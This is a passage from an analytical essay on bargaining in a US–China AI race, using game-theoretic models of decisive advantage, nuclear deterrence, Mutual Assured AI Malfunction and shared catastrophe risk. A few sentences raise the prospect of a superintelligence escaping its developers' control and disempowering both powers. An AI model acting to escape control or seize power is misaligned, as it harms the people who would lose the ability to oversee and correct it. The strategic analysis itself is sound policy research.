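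Both powers would prefer to spend only 10 each and keep a net 40 each. But if one did so, the other could raise its spending to about 22, claim 68% of the resources and keep a net 47, leaving the more cautious power with a net of about 22. Neither can safely hold back unless it can check that the other is doing the same.

The incentive weakens if shares respond less to power. In the experiments by Anbarci and Feltovich described earlier, shares moved only about half as much as theory predicts. If both governments expected shares to respond this weakly, each would spend 12.5 instead of 25.

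Treating the race as an outside option would also help when the two sides are close, because a fallback worth less than half the prize would not affect the split. In the contest with unequal costs described above, racing is worth p² of the prize, so a lead would not increase the leader's share until its chance of winning passed about 71%. Near that threshold, however, the leader would have a strong reason to push ahead.

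The parties could also base the shares on their odds of winning at some past date, so that later spending wouldn't increase anyone's share. But a party whose odds had since improved could refuse to sign on the old terms. To remove the incentive to keep spending, the parties would need to pause the race during the talks, and the party in the lead might refuse.

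## Whether the winner would take nearly everything

In the two-power model used earlier, the winner of the race gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. The leader's bargaining position depends on that gap as well as on its odds of winning. If the winner would get only half of the long-term resources, even a country that is almost sure to win would have much less leverage over its rival.

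### What a decisive strategic advantage requires

For the winner of an AI race to gain a decisive strategic advantage, four things have to happen:

1. Its technical lead becomes very large and does not close.
2. It converts the lead into military or economic dominance.
3. It stops nuclear-armed rivals from retaliating, or limits the damage to a level it would accept.
4. Its position lasts, so that rivals never recover.

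If each of the four steps had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all four happening would be about 41%. People who expect a decisive advantage would put the later chances much closer to 100%, because an AI good enough to manage the second step could probably manage the third. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it "not at all clear" that such an advantage is possible. They also report that Coates, in a forthcoming manuscript, finds such an advantage unlikely because so many demanding technical conditions would have to hold.

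### Whether a small lead would grow

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case for a decisive advantage using its supporters' own writings. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that if AI systems greatly accelerated AI research, a lead of a few months could mean having far superhuman AI while rivals had only roughly human-level AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

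Whether a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose the trailing party follows the same path as the leader, six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Faster progress could therefore make a lead decisive even if the lead doesn't get any longer.

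Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any single step in capability would be enough for one country to dominate another. They imagine numbered levels of AI, where a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. On this view, dominance depends on the size of the gap, and several things tend to keep the gap small. If extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it. A trailing developer can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a shortcut known as distillation.

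A party that is behind can also steal the better model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, of which only the fifth would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and reaching even level four would take them much longer than a few months. But a stolen model's usefulness depends on how well the thief can run and improve it. If capability doubled every month and the thief needed three months to put the copy to work, the leader's model would by then be eight times as capable. Theft therefore keeps the race close when progress is slow, but much less so in the explosive case that worries people most.

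### How large the leads are now

Nobody has a good unit for measuring a country's lead in AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore look at the same models and disagree about who was ahead.

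Patell and Guest think the United States has several advantages in AI development and some chance of acquiring powerful AI significantly before anyone else. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed in 2025 that skilled researchers still moved between leading laboratories and between countries, and that developers were releasing many frontier models for anyone to download. They took this as evidence that no real race had begun. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, likewise think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, today's gap is weak evidence of how large the gap would be if China tried as hard as it could.

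Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research are arguably visible, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents. That is still far from a runaway lead. If writing code took up half of a research project and AI made it instantaneous, the project would finish only twice as fast, because the other work, such as choosing what to try and waiting for experiments to run, would take as long as before. For a lead to run away, AI would have to take over nearly all of the process, including the parts that more programmers wouldn't speed up.

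### Turning a lead into dominance

A party with a better AI model would still have to turn it into military power. Amadori and colleagues list the capabilities that supporters of the dominance view expect better AI to produce, including new weapons of mass destruction, crippling cyberattacks, coordinated swarms of drones and a huge expansion of factory output. Sceptics accept much of this but question the timing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that a lead in AI is unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and robotics is advancing too slowly to produce them quickly.

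A country could also pull ahead without attacking anyone. Forethought has examined whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, and whether the first to reach space could keep what it found there. Normally a larger economy does not pull away just because it is larger. If two economies both grow at 3% a year, the one that starts with two-thirds of their combined output still has two-thirds a century later. But suppose AI and robots do all the work, so that a bigger economy builds more of them, makes discoveries faster and therefore grows at a faster rate. In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

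dY/dt = kY², so 1/Y falls by k each year

Here Y is output and k is a constant. If the leader starts at 2 and its rival at 1, then by the time the leader's output has grown tenfold to 20, the rival's has reached only 1.8. The leader's share of total output has risen from 67% to 92%, and it reaches 99% when the leader's output has grown a hundredfold.

This model exaggerates, because taken literally it makes output infinite in a finite time. Real growth would run into limits on land, energy and materials, and a rival might be able to buy or copy the leader's inventions instead of relying only on its own. Those limits might not help the trailing party much, though. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a leader that ran out of room on Earth would have a strong reason to build in space, and could get there first.

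### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argue that nuclear weapons limit how far one country can coerce another, because a threatened country can raise the risk of nuclear war over whatever it cares about most. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy gave the example of the United States, which cannot dictate terms to Russia despite having an economy around fifteen times as large and far stronger conventional forces.

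The limit depends on a secure second strike, meaning the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Lalwani describes three ways to defeat one. A state could destroy all of its rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliatory strike.

Submarines are the hardest part of the first approach. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, the search area is tens of millions of square miles, and engineers design the boats to be silent. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they have collided with each other underwater. AI might help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the hunted side can respond with jamming, decoys, or recordings of a submarine played through underwater loudspeakers. The attacker has to find every boat at the same time, and Winter-Levy says each one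 could carry as many as 200 warheads. If the attacker had a 95% chance of finding each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, it would find all ten only about 60% of the time.

Other routes are also difficult. Lawfare notes that American nuclear weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, though someone might hack the systems that transmit launch orders. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the interview, some states have systems designed to retaliate even if an attack cuts off their commanders. The summary adds that a 95% effective first strike would still leave the attacker facing vast damage. Against an arsenal of 600 warheads, such a strike would leave 30.

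*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a formula for how valuable a prize must be to justify a first strike. Let π be the chance that the strike prevents retaliation, D the damage if it does not, and I the cost of striking. The attacker breaks even when the prize is worth:

V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

If I is small, striking pays only when π is above D/(V + D). If retaliation would do 19 times as much harm as the prize is worth, π has to exceed 95%, and if it would do 99 times as much, π has to exceed 99%. The paper contrasts this with a race to artificial general intelligence, where it assumes the loser has no second strike and ends up with roughly nothing. That assumption is the point in dispute for a race between the United States and China, since the loser would start with a nuclear arsenal.

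The case that deterrence would fail depends mostly on speed. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the class will serve until late in the century. OpenAI has published a thought experiment in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, the navy would face a century's worth of progress with submarines designed for the old pace. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (AI Frontiers, June 2026) argues that falling costs could also weaken deterrence. If AI made military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s, a leader could afford systems for destroying a rival's arsenal that are now too expensive, and the rival could not build countermeasures quickly enough. Aschenbrenner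 similarly imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

Much of the optimism about submarines depends on both sides having time to respond to each other. Lalwani grants that a very fast takeoff "could really change the calculus". But James Fearon, the political scientist who wrote about settlements between well-informed states, thinks countermeasures could defeat such attacks and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures, according to Rendall and colleagues. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection Perry World House published with the RAND Corporation, argues that a mistaken belief that deterrence had failed could be as destabilising as a real failure. That risk would remain even if Fearon is right.

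The leading party would also have to trust its own system. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against a real opponent, so some doubt would remain however good the technology was. This seems a good reason to expect the leading party to hesitate to attack. It is a weaker reason to think a trailing party could safely refuse a demand, because that party's government would also have doubts about whether its missiles still worked.

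### Whether the advantage would last

A winner could make its position permanent by forcibly stopping every other AI programme, which Amadori and colleagues describe as the last step of the dominance view. They add that the winning state might not remain internally stable. It would also have to keep control of its own AI, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the explosive progress needed for a huge lead would make losing control more likely. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that a superintelligence that escaped American control could disempower both the United States and China.

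### A laboratory's lead and its government's

Private companies do most of the AI development in the United States, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each had the most capable model at some point. The bargain depends partly on whether the US government can take control of what they build. Suppose that each of three American laboratories has a 30% chance of winning and a Chinese laboratory has 10%. If the US government could take over any American winner, it would bargain with China as if it had a 90% chance of winning, and it would not care which of the three was ahead. If it could do so only half the time, its own chance would be 45%, and each company would have a 15% chance of winning and staying in control.

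Patell and Guest think the distinction between companies and the government matters less than it might seem. The government can buy AI from independent companies, and in 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military awards worth up to $200 million. The two could also become more closely tied, and rivals may believe they already are. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as a sign of American state power.

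All this makes it reasonable to treat the United States as one party in talks with China, but it does not settle who would hold power inside the United States. A government that buys a laboratory's services does not necessarily control the laboratory, and if it waited to take control until the laboratory had superintelligence, it might be too late. Before then, the government has courts, police and an army, which the laboratory lacks. A laboratory with a six-month lead over its competitors is therefore far from being able to claim most of the future.

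### If the loser keeps a share

Winner-takes-all is one end of a range. Suppose that whoever loses the race keeps a share λ (lambda) of the long-term resources. The leader gets 1 − λ if it wins, with probability p, and λ if it loses. On average it gets:

p(1 − λ) + (1 − p)λ = λ + p(1 − 2λ)

At λ = 0 this is p. At λ = ½ the leader gets half regardless of its odds, because the winner and loser get equal shares. If racing wastes nothing and both parties are risk-neutral, these averages are the only split both would accept.

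| Share the loser keeps (λ) | Leader's share at p = 0.8 | Leader's share at p = 0.9 | Leader's share at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 82% | 89.2% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 74% | 79.4% |
| 0.4 | 56% | 58% | 59.8% |

The loser's share matters most when the leader is nearly certain to win. At λ = 0, the trailing party's share approaches zero as p nears 1, whereas at λ = 0.2 it never falls below 20%. The formula can also cover uncertainty about whether a decisive advantage is possible. If there is a 50% chance that the winner could take everything, and otherwise the loser would keep 40%, the average λ is 0.2.

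The two sides might keep different shares after a defeat. If the trailing party would keep 20% of the long-term future after losing but the leader would keep nothing, a leader with a 90% chance of winning expects 72%. If only the leader would keep 20%, it expects 92%. A trailing party therefore gains far more by protecting what it would keep than by attacking what the leader would keep, because it will probably lose.

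When the parties are risk-averse, guaranteeing the loser a share protects the trailing party but also limits how much it can get from a deal. In the logarithmic version of the two-power model at p = 0.9, letting the loser keep 2,000 of 10,000 units instead of 1 raises the trailing party's minimum from 2.5 units to about 2,300. It also raises the leader's minimum, from 3,981 units to about 6,960, because the leader has less to fear from losing. The trailing party can then get between 23% and 30%, whereas before it could get anything from almost nothing to 60%.

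A smaller prize also weakens the reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give each country a payoff of 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Because they doubt that winning brings complete dominance, they lower the 4 to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, since it has the same payoff as restraint if the rival holds back and a higher one if the rival races. Restraint would be the better response to a rival's restraint only if the payoff from racing alone fell below 3. They warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so a tie is a fragile basis for their conclusion.

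λ is hard to estimate, partly because nuclear weapons protect some things better than others. A country can credibly risk nuclear war to save its territory or its government, but much less credibly over a distant star. Winter-Levy says that contests between nuclear powers go to the side with more resolve, and few governments would show much resolve about other galaxies. A winner might therefore leave its rival's borders alone and settle the rest of the universe by itself. The loser would stay independent, but λ would still be close to zero because everything on Earth is a tiny part of the long-term resources. Deterrence would secure a real share for the trailing party only if it could also stop the winner from expanding into space alone.

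### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it did not use them to take over the world. It did not even prevent the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on eastern Europe and blockading West Berlin in 1948.

The American nuclear monopoly did not meet most of the conditions for a decisive advantage. It ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb with help from spies in the American programme. The United States also could not easily convert its lead into dominance, because it had only nine bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response to an attack. According to the summary of their interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani think ethical, political and normative constraints held the United States back. These probably mattered, but with so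 few bombs it is difficult to tell whether the United States was unwilling to seek dominance or unable to achieve it.

The United States also tried to negotiate while it was ahead. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority should own or control all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium mines. No country would be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and it objected to inspections and to losing its veto. The commission approved the plan at the end of the year by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

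The Soviet Union expected to have its own bomb before long, so its position without a deal was going to improve. The plan would have stopped its research while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make them. Like the small but growing movement that Tomasik describes, the Soviet Union had little reason to settle early. In the AI argument, by contrast, the trailing party expects to fall further behind, so it should settle early.

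The nuclear comparison is weakest on that point. Atomic bombs did not design better bombs, and owning them did not make the American economy grow faster. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that AI may follow the nuclear path from the pursuit of monopoly to mutual deterrence, but the Soviet Union had years to catch up. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers a scenario in which the United States had built long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when Soviet forces still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. It argues that the temptation to strike first would have been strong. It also argues that actual progress was slow enough for each side to secure its ability to strike back, and that AI could remove that protection.

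Other differences favour today's trailing parties. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons when the American monopoly began, while China and Russia already have large arsenals. Soviet spies could bring home designs, but Soviet industry still had to produce the plutonium, whereas anyone with enough computing power can run a stolen AI model.

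## What trailing parties can block, and what that is worth

China might lose a race to transformative AI and still be able to stop the United States from winning it. Russia has little hope of winning, but it might be able to do the same. Spoiler capacity is a party's ability to deny or damage a prize it cannot win. It can earn that party a share because it lowers the leader's disagreement payoff, which is what the leader expects to get from racing without a deal. A leader that expects interference will therefore give up more of the prize to avoid it.

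### What a threatened strike is worth

Suppose the leader is certain to win a prize of 1 unless somebody stops it, and the trailing party can strike the leader's AI programme first. The strike succeeds with probability q, and if it does, nobody gets the prize. The trailing party loses k by striking, whether or not the strike succeeds, and k includes the expected harm from retaliation. If the leader wins without a deal, it subordinates the trailing party, which loses L. Both k and L are in the same units as the prize.

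A trailing party that does nothing loses L. If it strikes, it pays k and still has a 1 − q chance of losing L. Its threat is therefore credible only if:

qL > k

The disagreement payoffs are then 1 − q for the leader and −k − (1 − q)L for the trailing party. Under an agreement, the leader takes the prize undisturbed, leaves the trailing party independent and gives it a share. Together they have 1, so the surplus is q + k + (1 − q)L. If they split it evenly, the trailing party's share is:

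(q − k − (1 − q)L)/2

Let q be 0.6, k be 0.1 and L be 0.5. The threat is credible because qL is 0.3, which is greater than k. Without a deal, the leader expects 0.4 and the trailing party −0.3, so an agreement adds 0.9. Splitting this equally gives each side 0.45 more than it would expect without a deal, so the leader gets 0.85 and the trailing party 0.15. Without the threat, the leader could refuse to negotiate and get the whole prize, leaving the trailing party with 0.

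Nash's solution also gives the trailing party 15%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it 24%, because the leader's ideal payoff cannot exceed the whole prize. No solution that satisfies individual rationality can give the trailing party more than 60%, since the leader expects 40% if it refuses a deal.

The threat of a strike is worth more if both sides pause the race while they talk, because racing is then an outside option, something the leader can leave the talks to do. The threat cuts the value of racing to the leader from 1 to 0.4 of the prize. Two equally patient parties would agree on a 50–50 split, and the leader can't use the option of racing to get more than half because racing is worth less than that.

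The trailing party's fear of losing makes its threat credible, but it also reduces how much the party can gain by making the threat. The next table keeps q at 0.6 and k at 0.1.

| Loss from subordination (L) | Is the threat credible? | Trailing party's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No | 0 |
| 0.2 | Yes | 21% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 15% |
| 1 | Yes | 5% |
| 1.25 | Yes | 0 |

A country that would lose little under the leader's rule has no reason to strike. One that dreads subordination would strike, but it has more to fear if the strike fails, so it will accept a worse deal to avoid striking. In the last row of the table, it gets only its independence. Many governments probably value their independence more than any share of distant galaxies, which would put them near the bottom of the table.

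Two trailing parties with this capacity do better than one. If each has an independent 60% chance of success, the leader's programme survives both strikes only 16% of the time. An even three-way split of the surplus then gives each trailing party 22% and the leader 56%. But each trailing party would rather the other struck. If one is sure to strike, a second strike raises the chance of success only from 60% to 84%. That increase is worth 0.12 to the second party, barely more than the 0.1 it loses by striking. If striking lost it 0.15, it would still strike alone, but it would not join a strike the other was sure to make.

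### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the great powers can already sabotage any rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, and would do so before it succeeded. They think the threat of sabotage can deter such attempts. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

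MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage rather than on retaliation, as nuclear deterrence does. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if nobody could trace the saboteur.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), breaks the argument into three premises, with the United States in the lead:

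1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence.
2. To avoid that, China will sabotage American AI development enough to delay it by at least six months.
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney gives the first premise a 70% chance of being true. He gives the second 60% if the first holds, and the third 60% if both do, so the whole argument has about a 25% chance. That figure is not an estimate of q, because a six-month delay is a much smaller achievement than denying the prize.

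In the model, the first premise makes L large, and the second requires qL to exceed k. The third is that the leader would rather settle than take the risk.

China would have to believe in the danger before acting on it. IAPS notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so American success might take China by surprise. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly across fields, so that neither side gains total superiority at any single moment. He reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition this way too. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security services routinely prepare for such threats, and that Chinese analysts are probably as alert as American ones. Like Aschenbrenner, they think a short lead could quickly become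 overwhelming.

### Whether a rival could tell when to act

A state that threatens sabotage needs a red line, a point at which it would act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing that line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human help.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, objects that this line comes too late. A rival would have very little time between spotting automated research and facing a decisive military advantage. A leader could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Drawing the line earlier is difficult because models improve at many tasks at once, and even developers cannot predict how capable a new model will be.

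MIRI also argues that the proposal is circular. A state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win the right to inspect its rival's projects, but without inspections it can't tell when to carry out the threat.

Evidence that spies collect from outside may mislead them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres are easier to track than new algorithms. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that it had built comparatively cheaply. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud-computing service, the United States might mistake this for a final push towards superintelligence and attack.

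Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise red line. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken the grid down. They also say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, long enough to respond. Their reply addresses vague red lines better than poor visibility, because a government would notice at once if its power grid failed but might not notice a research programme speeding up inside another country.

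Poor visibility can greatly reduce a trailing party's share. Suppose the party has only a 50% chance of detecting the danger in time, and does nothing if it doesn't. In the main example, the chance of stopping the leader then falls from 60% to 30%. The leader's disagreement payoff rises to 0.7, the trailing party's falls to −0.4, and the trailing party's share drops from 15% to zero.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project or delay it

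In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney note that a state can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its work elsewhere. It could also put its computers underground or spread a model's training over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily. Protecting them would take time and money that the leader could otherwise spend on research, so even a leader that went ahead despite the threat would make slower progress.

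MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a determined state. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises on AI competition, teams playing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's projects, but both have continued at a slower pace. MIRI acknowledges that the sample of exercises is small.

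A delay takes away almost none of a future that could last billions of years, so it matters mainly if it changes who wins or gives the parties time to reach an agreement. A year's delay might let China catch up with the United States, but it would help Russia much less, which gives Russia a reason to prefer more drastic action. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that countries in this position might choose preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing the best models.

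### Whether the leader would back down

A leader can weaken the threat without protecting its data centres, by making a strike worse for the attacker. In the main example, raising k from 0.1 to 0.3 is enough to make the threat no longer credible. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

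The United States also has reasons to compromise. IAPS argues that American voters do not much want world dominance and would badly want to avoid a nuclear war. China might make a settlement easier by limiting its own AI development in return. But American leaders could fear looking weak, or they could dismiss China's threat as a bluff, since many of its "final warnings" have come to little. China could show it was serious by starting with minor sabotage, but this would risk starting the conflict it wanted to avoid.

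Mazarr thinks the risk is too great. In an earlier essay, he and his RAND Corporation colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. They also warned that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and might attack over a misunderstanding. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that these dangers exist, but blame them on the race to superintelligence itself. They think conflict would be less likely with agreed warnings and inspections than if each side improvised.

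The RAND essay also objects, in a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state that halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to halt. This is a strong objection to using MAIM to stop AI development, but a weaker one when the trailing party is bargaining for a share. In the main example, the leader would get 0 by halting, 0.4 by racing on, and 0.85 by finishing the project under a deal. But the trailing party would have to let the project finish and trust the leader to hand over the promised share afterwards.

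### Leverage without an attack

Some parties can slow a leader by refusing to supply it. Hendrycks and Khoja write that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are fragile enough for powerful states to block for months or years. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. The United States has used export controls since 2022 to keep advanced chips from China. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which many high-tech industries need, and restricted exports of some during its 2025 trade dispute with the United States.

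Suppose that losing a supplier would cut the leader's chance of winning from 90% to 70%. The supplier's cooperation is worth 20% of the prize to the leader, and splitting that gain evenly would give the supplier 10%. If the leader needed two suppliers to get the same gain, an even three-way split would give each party about 7%. If either supplier could replace the other, competition between them would push the share a supplier could get down towards the least it would accept.

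Export controls take time to have an effect because chips already delivered keep working. If the leader's stock of chips doubles every year, a boycott that begins a year before the end of the race leaves it with half the chips it would have had, while one that begins a month before the end leaves it with about 6% fewer. Suppliers are also vulnerable to pressure. Taiwan relies on American military support, and ASML's most advanced machines contain American parts, so neither can bargain with the United States as an equal.

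Energy gives most countries less leverage than chips, because a laboratory can buy electricity in many places. A country that already hosts the leader's data centres has more leverage, since its government can order them to close. A large market such as the European Union can restrict the leader's sales there. That matters to a company that needs the revenue to keep racing, but much less to a government that can fund its own programme.

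Employees can also refuse to cooperate. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within days. Researchers with this much influence could demand limits on how their employer used a decisive lead. But the lead might become decisive because AI had taken over the researchers' work, which would also reduce their influence.

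The leading laboratory's own government has the most direct control, because it can license, inspect or close the laboratory. Other governments have this authority only over what a foreign laboratory does within their borders. MIRI suggests that states place their red lines at chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily than research. These limits would be easier to enforce, but they would delay some of AI's benefits.

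Most countries have very little leverage of this kind. They make no essential part of an advanced chip, host few large data centres and could not credibly threaten a great power's laboratories. They could organise a joint boycott, but it would do the leader little harm if they supplied nothing it needed. Future generations and animals cannot threaten anyone. Parties without leverage depend on someone who has it to bargain for them. In Tomasik's story of the two movements, for example, wild animals gain from the settlement only because the welfarists have a 20% chance of winning.

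### Why the leverage may disappear

A trailing party could lose its spoiler capacity just when it needs it most. Mazarr argues that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival struck could use it to block the strike. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility of a slower decline, in which each side uses up its methods of sabotage while the other strengthens its defences, until no method works. The next table again uses a cost of 0.1 and a loss from subordination of 0.5.

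| Chance that a strike succeeds | Is the threat credible? | What the trailing party gets |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Yes | Independence and 30% of the prize |
| 60% | Yes | Independence and 15% |
| 40% | Yes | Independence only |
| 10% | No | Whatever the leader chooses to allow |

When a strike has a 20% to 40% chance of success, the trailing party would still strike if talks failed, but the most it can expect from a deal is to be left alone, without a share of the long-term future.

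A leader that expects its defences to improve therefore gains by prolonging the talks. The trailing party may strike early because it expects to be unable to strike later. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* uses the term "breakout time" for the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Rivals have to detect the attempt and respond within that time. Countries could lengthen it by dismantling data centres or chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922.

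Some current proposals would make this leverage end sooner. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure, and to promise not to attack China's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient instead of trying to win the race or restrict its pace. These measures could make a war over AI less likely, but if only the leader adopted them, they would also lower q and therefore the trailing party's share.

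A trailing party could ask the leader to leave its projects exposed to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers an international ban on putting data centres in bunkers or on submarines, and MAIM's supporters also want states to avoid drastic hardening. But a ban on bunkers would preserve the trailing party's leverage only until the leader's AI could stop an attack on an unprotected building.

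## How shared catastrophe risk changes the bargain

An AI race could end badly even if nobody attacks a data centre. The winner might lose control of the system it built, or the rivalry might start a war. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to raise the chance that a crisis over Taiwan turns into a war. Either disaster could ruin the leader along with everyone else, so a leader that takes the danger seriously has its own reason to want a deal. Even a country that could never sabotage the leader's programme can then bargain by offering to help avoid the race.

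### A larger surplus and a more even split

Suppose that racing ends in catastrophe with chance r. Nobody then gets the prize, which is worth 1, and the leader loses a further C₁ and the trailing party a further C₂. If there is no catastrophe, the leader wins with chance p. The disagreement payoffs are:

d₁ = (1 − r)p − rC₁ and d₂ = (1 − r)(1 − p) − rC₂

Suppose also that a deal removes the risk completely. The parties then have the whole prize to divide, and the surplus is r(1 + C₁ + C₂). The Nash solution splits it evenly when both sides are risk-neutral, so the leader's share is:

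(1 − r)p + r/2 + r(C₂ − C₁)/2

With p at 0.9 and no risk, 90–10 is the only split both sides would accept. If r is 0.3 and both sides lose only the prize in a catastrophe, the leader would accept as little as 63% and the trailing party as little as 7%. Any split that gives the leader between 63% and 93% is better for both than racing. If each side would also lose an amount equal to the prize (C₁ = C₂ = 1), the leader would accept as little as 33%, and the trailing party would accept a share of zero rather than race.

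The Nash split is 78–22 in both cases, because equal losses cancel out. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the leader less, about 71%, when the losses are large.

With equal losses, the leader's share is a weighted average of its odds of winning and one half, and r is the weight on the half:

| Chance that racing ends in catastrophe | Leader's share at p = 0.9 | Leader's share at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
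| 0 | 90% | 99% |
| 5% | 88% | 96.6% |
| 15% | 84% | 91.7% |
| 30% | 78% | 84.3% |
| 50% | 70% | 74.5% |

In the earlier examples of winner-takes-all races, the trailing party's share shrank towards zero as the leader became certain to win. With a shared risk of catastrophe, r, that share never falls below r/2, so when the risk is 30%, the trailing party gets at least 15% however far behind it is. It does better if both sides pause during the talks, which makes racing an outside option. It then gets 37% if each side would lose only the prize in a catastrophe, and 50% if each would lose twice as much.

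### Why the less frightened party does better

The last term in the formula depends on who would lose more in a catastrophe. With p at 0.9 and r at 0.3, the leader's share falls to 63% if only the leader would suffer a further loss (C₁ = 1, C₂ = 0). If only the trailing party would suffer one, the leader gets 93%, which is more than its 90% chance of winning.

A party with an extreme fear of catastrophe could lose its whole share. In this example, a leader that put C₁ above 5.2 would end up with nothing if its rival feared losing only the prize. *The Manhattan Trap* recalls that the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of ending humanity. A government gains by sounding calm about a catastrophe, just as it gains by hiding its fear of losing, so its public statements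 are poor evidence of what it believes.

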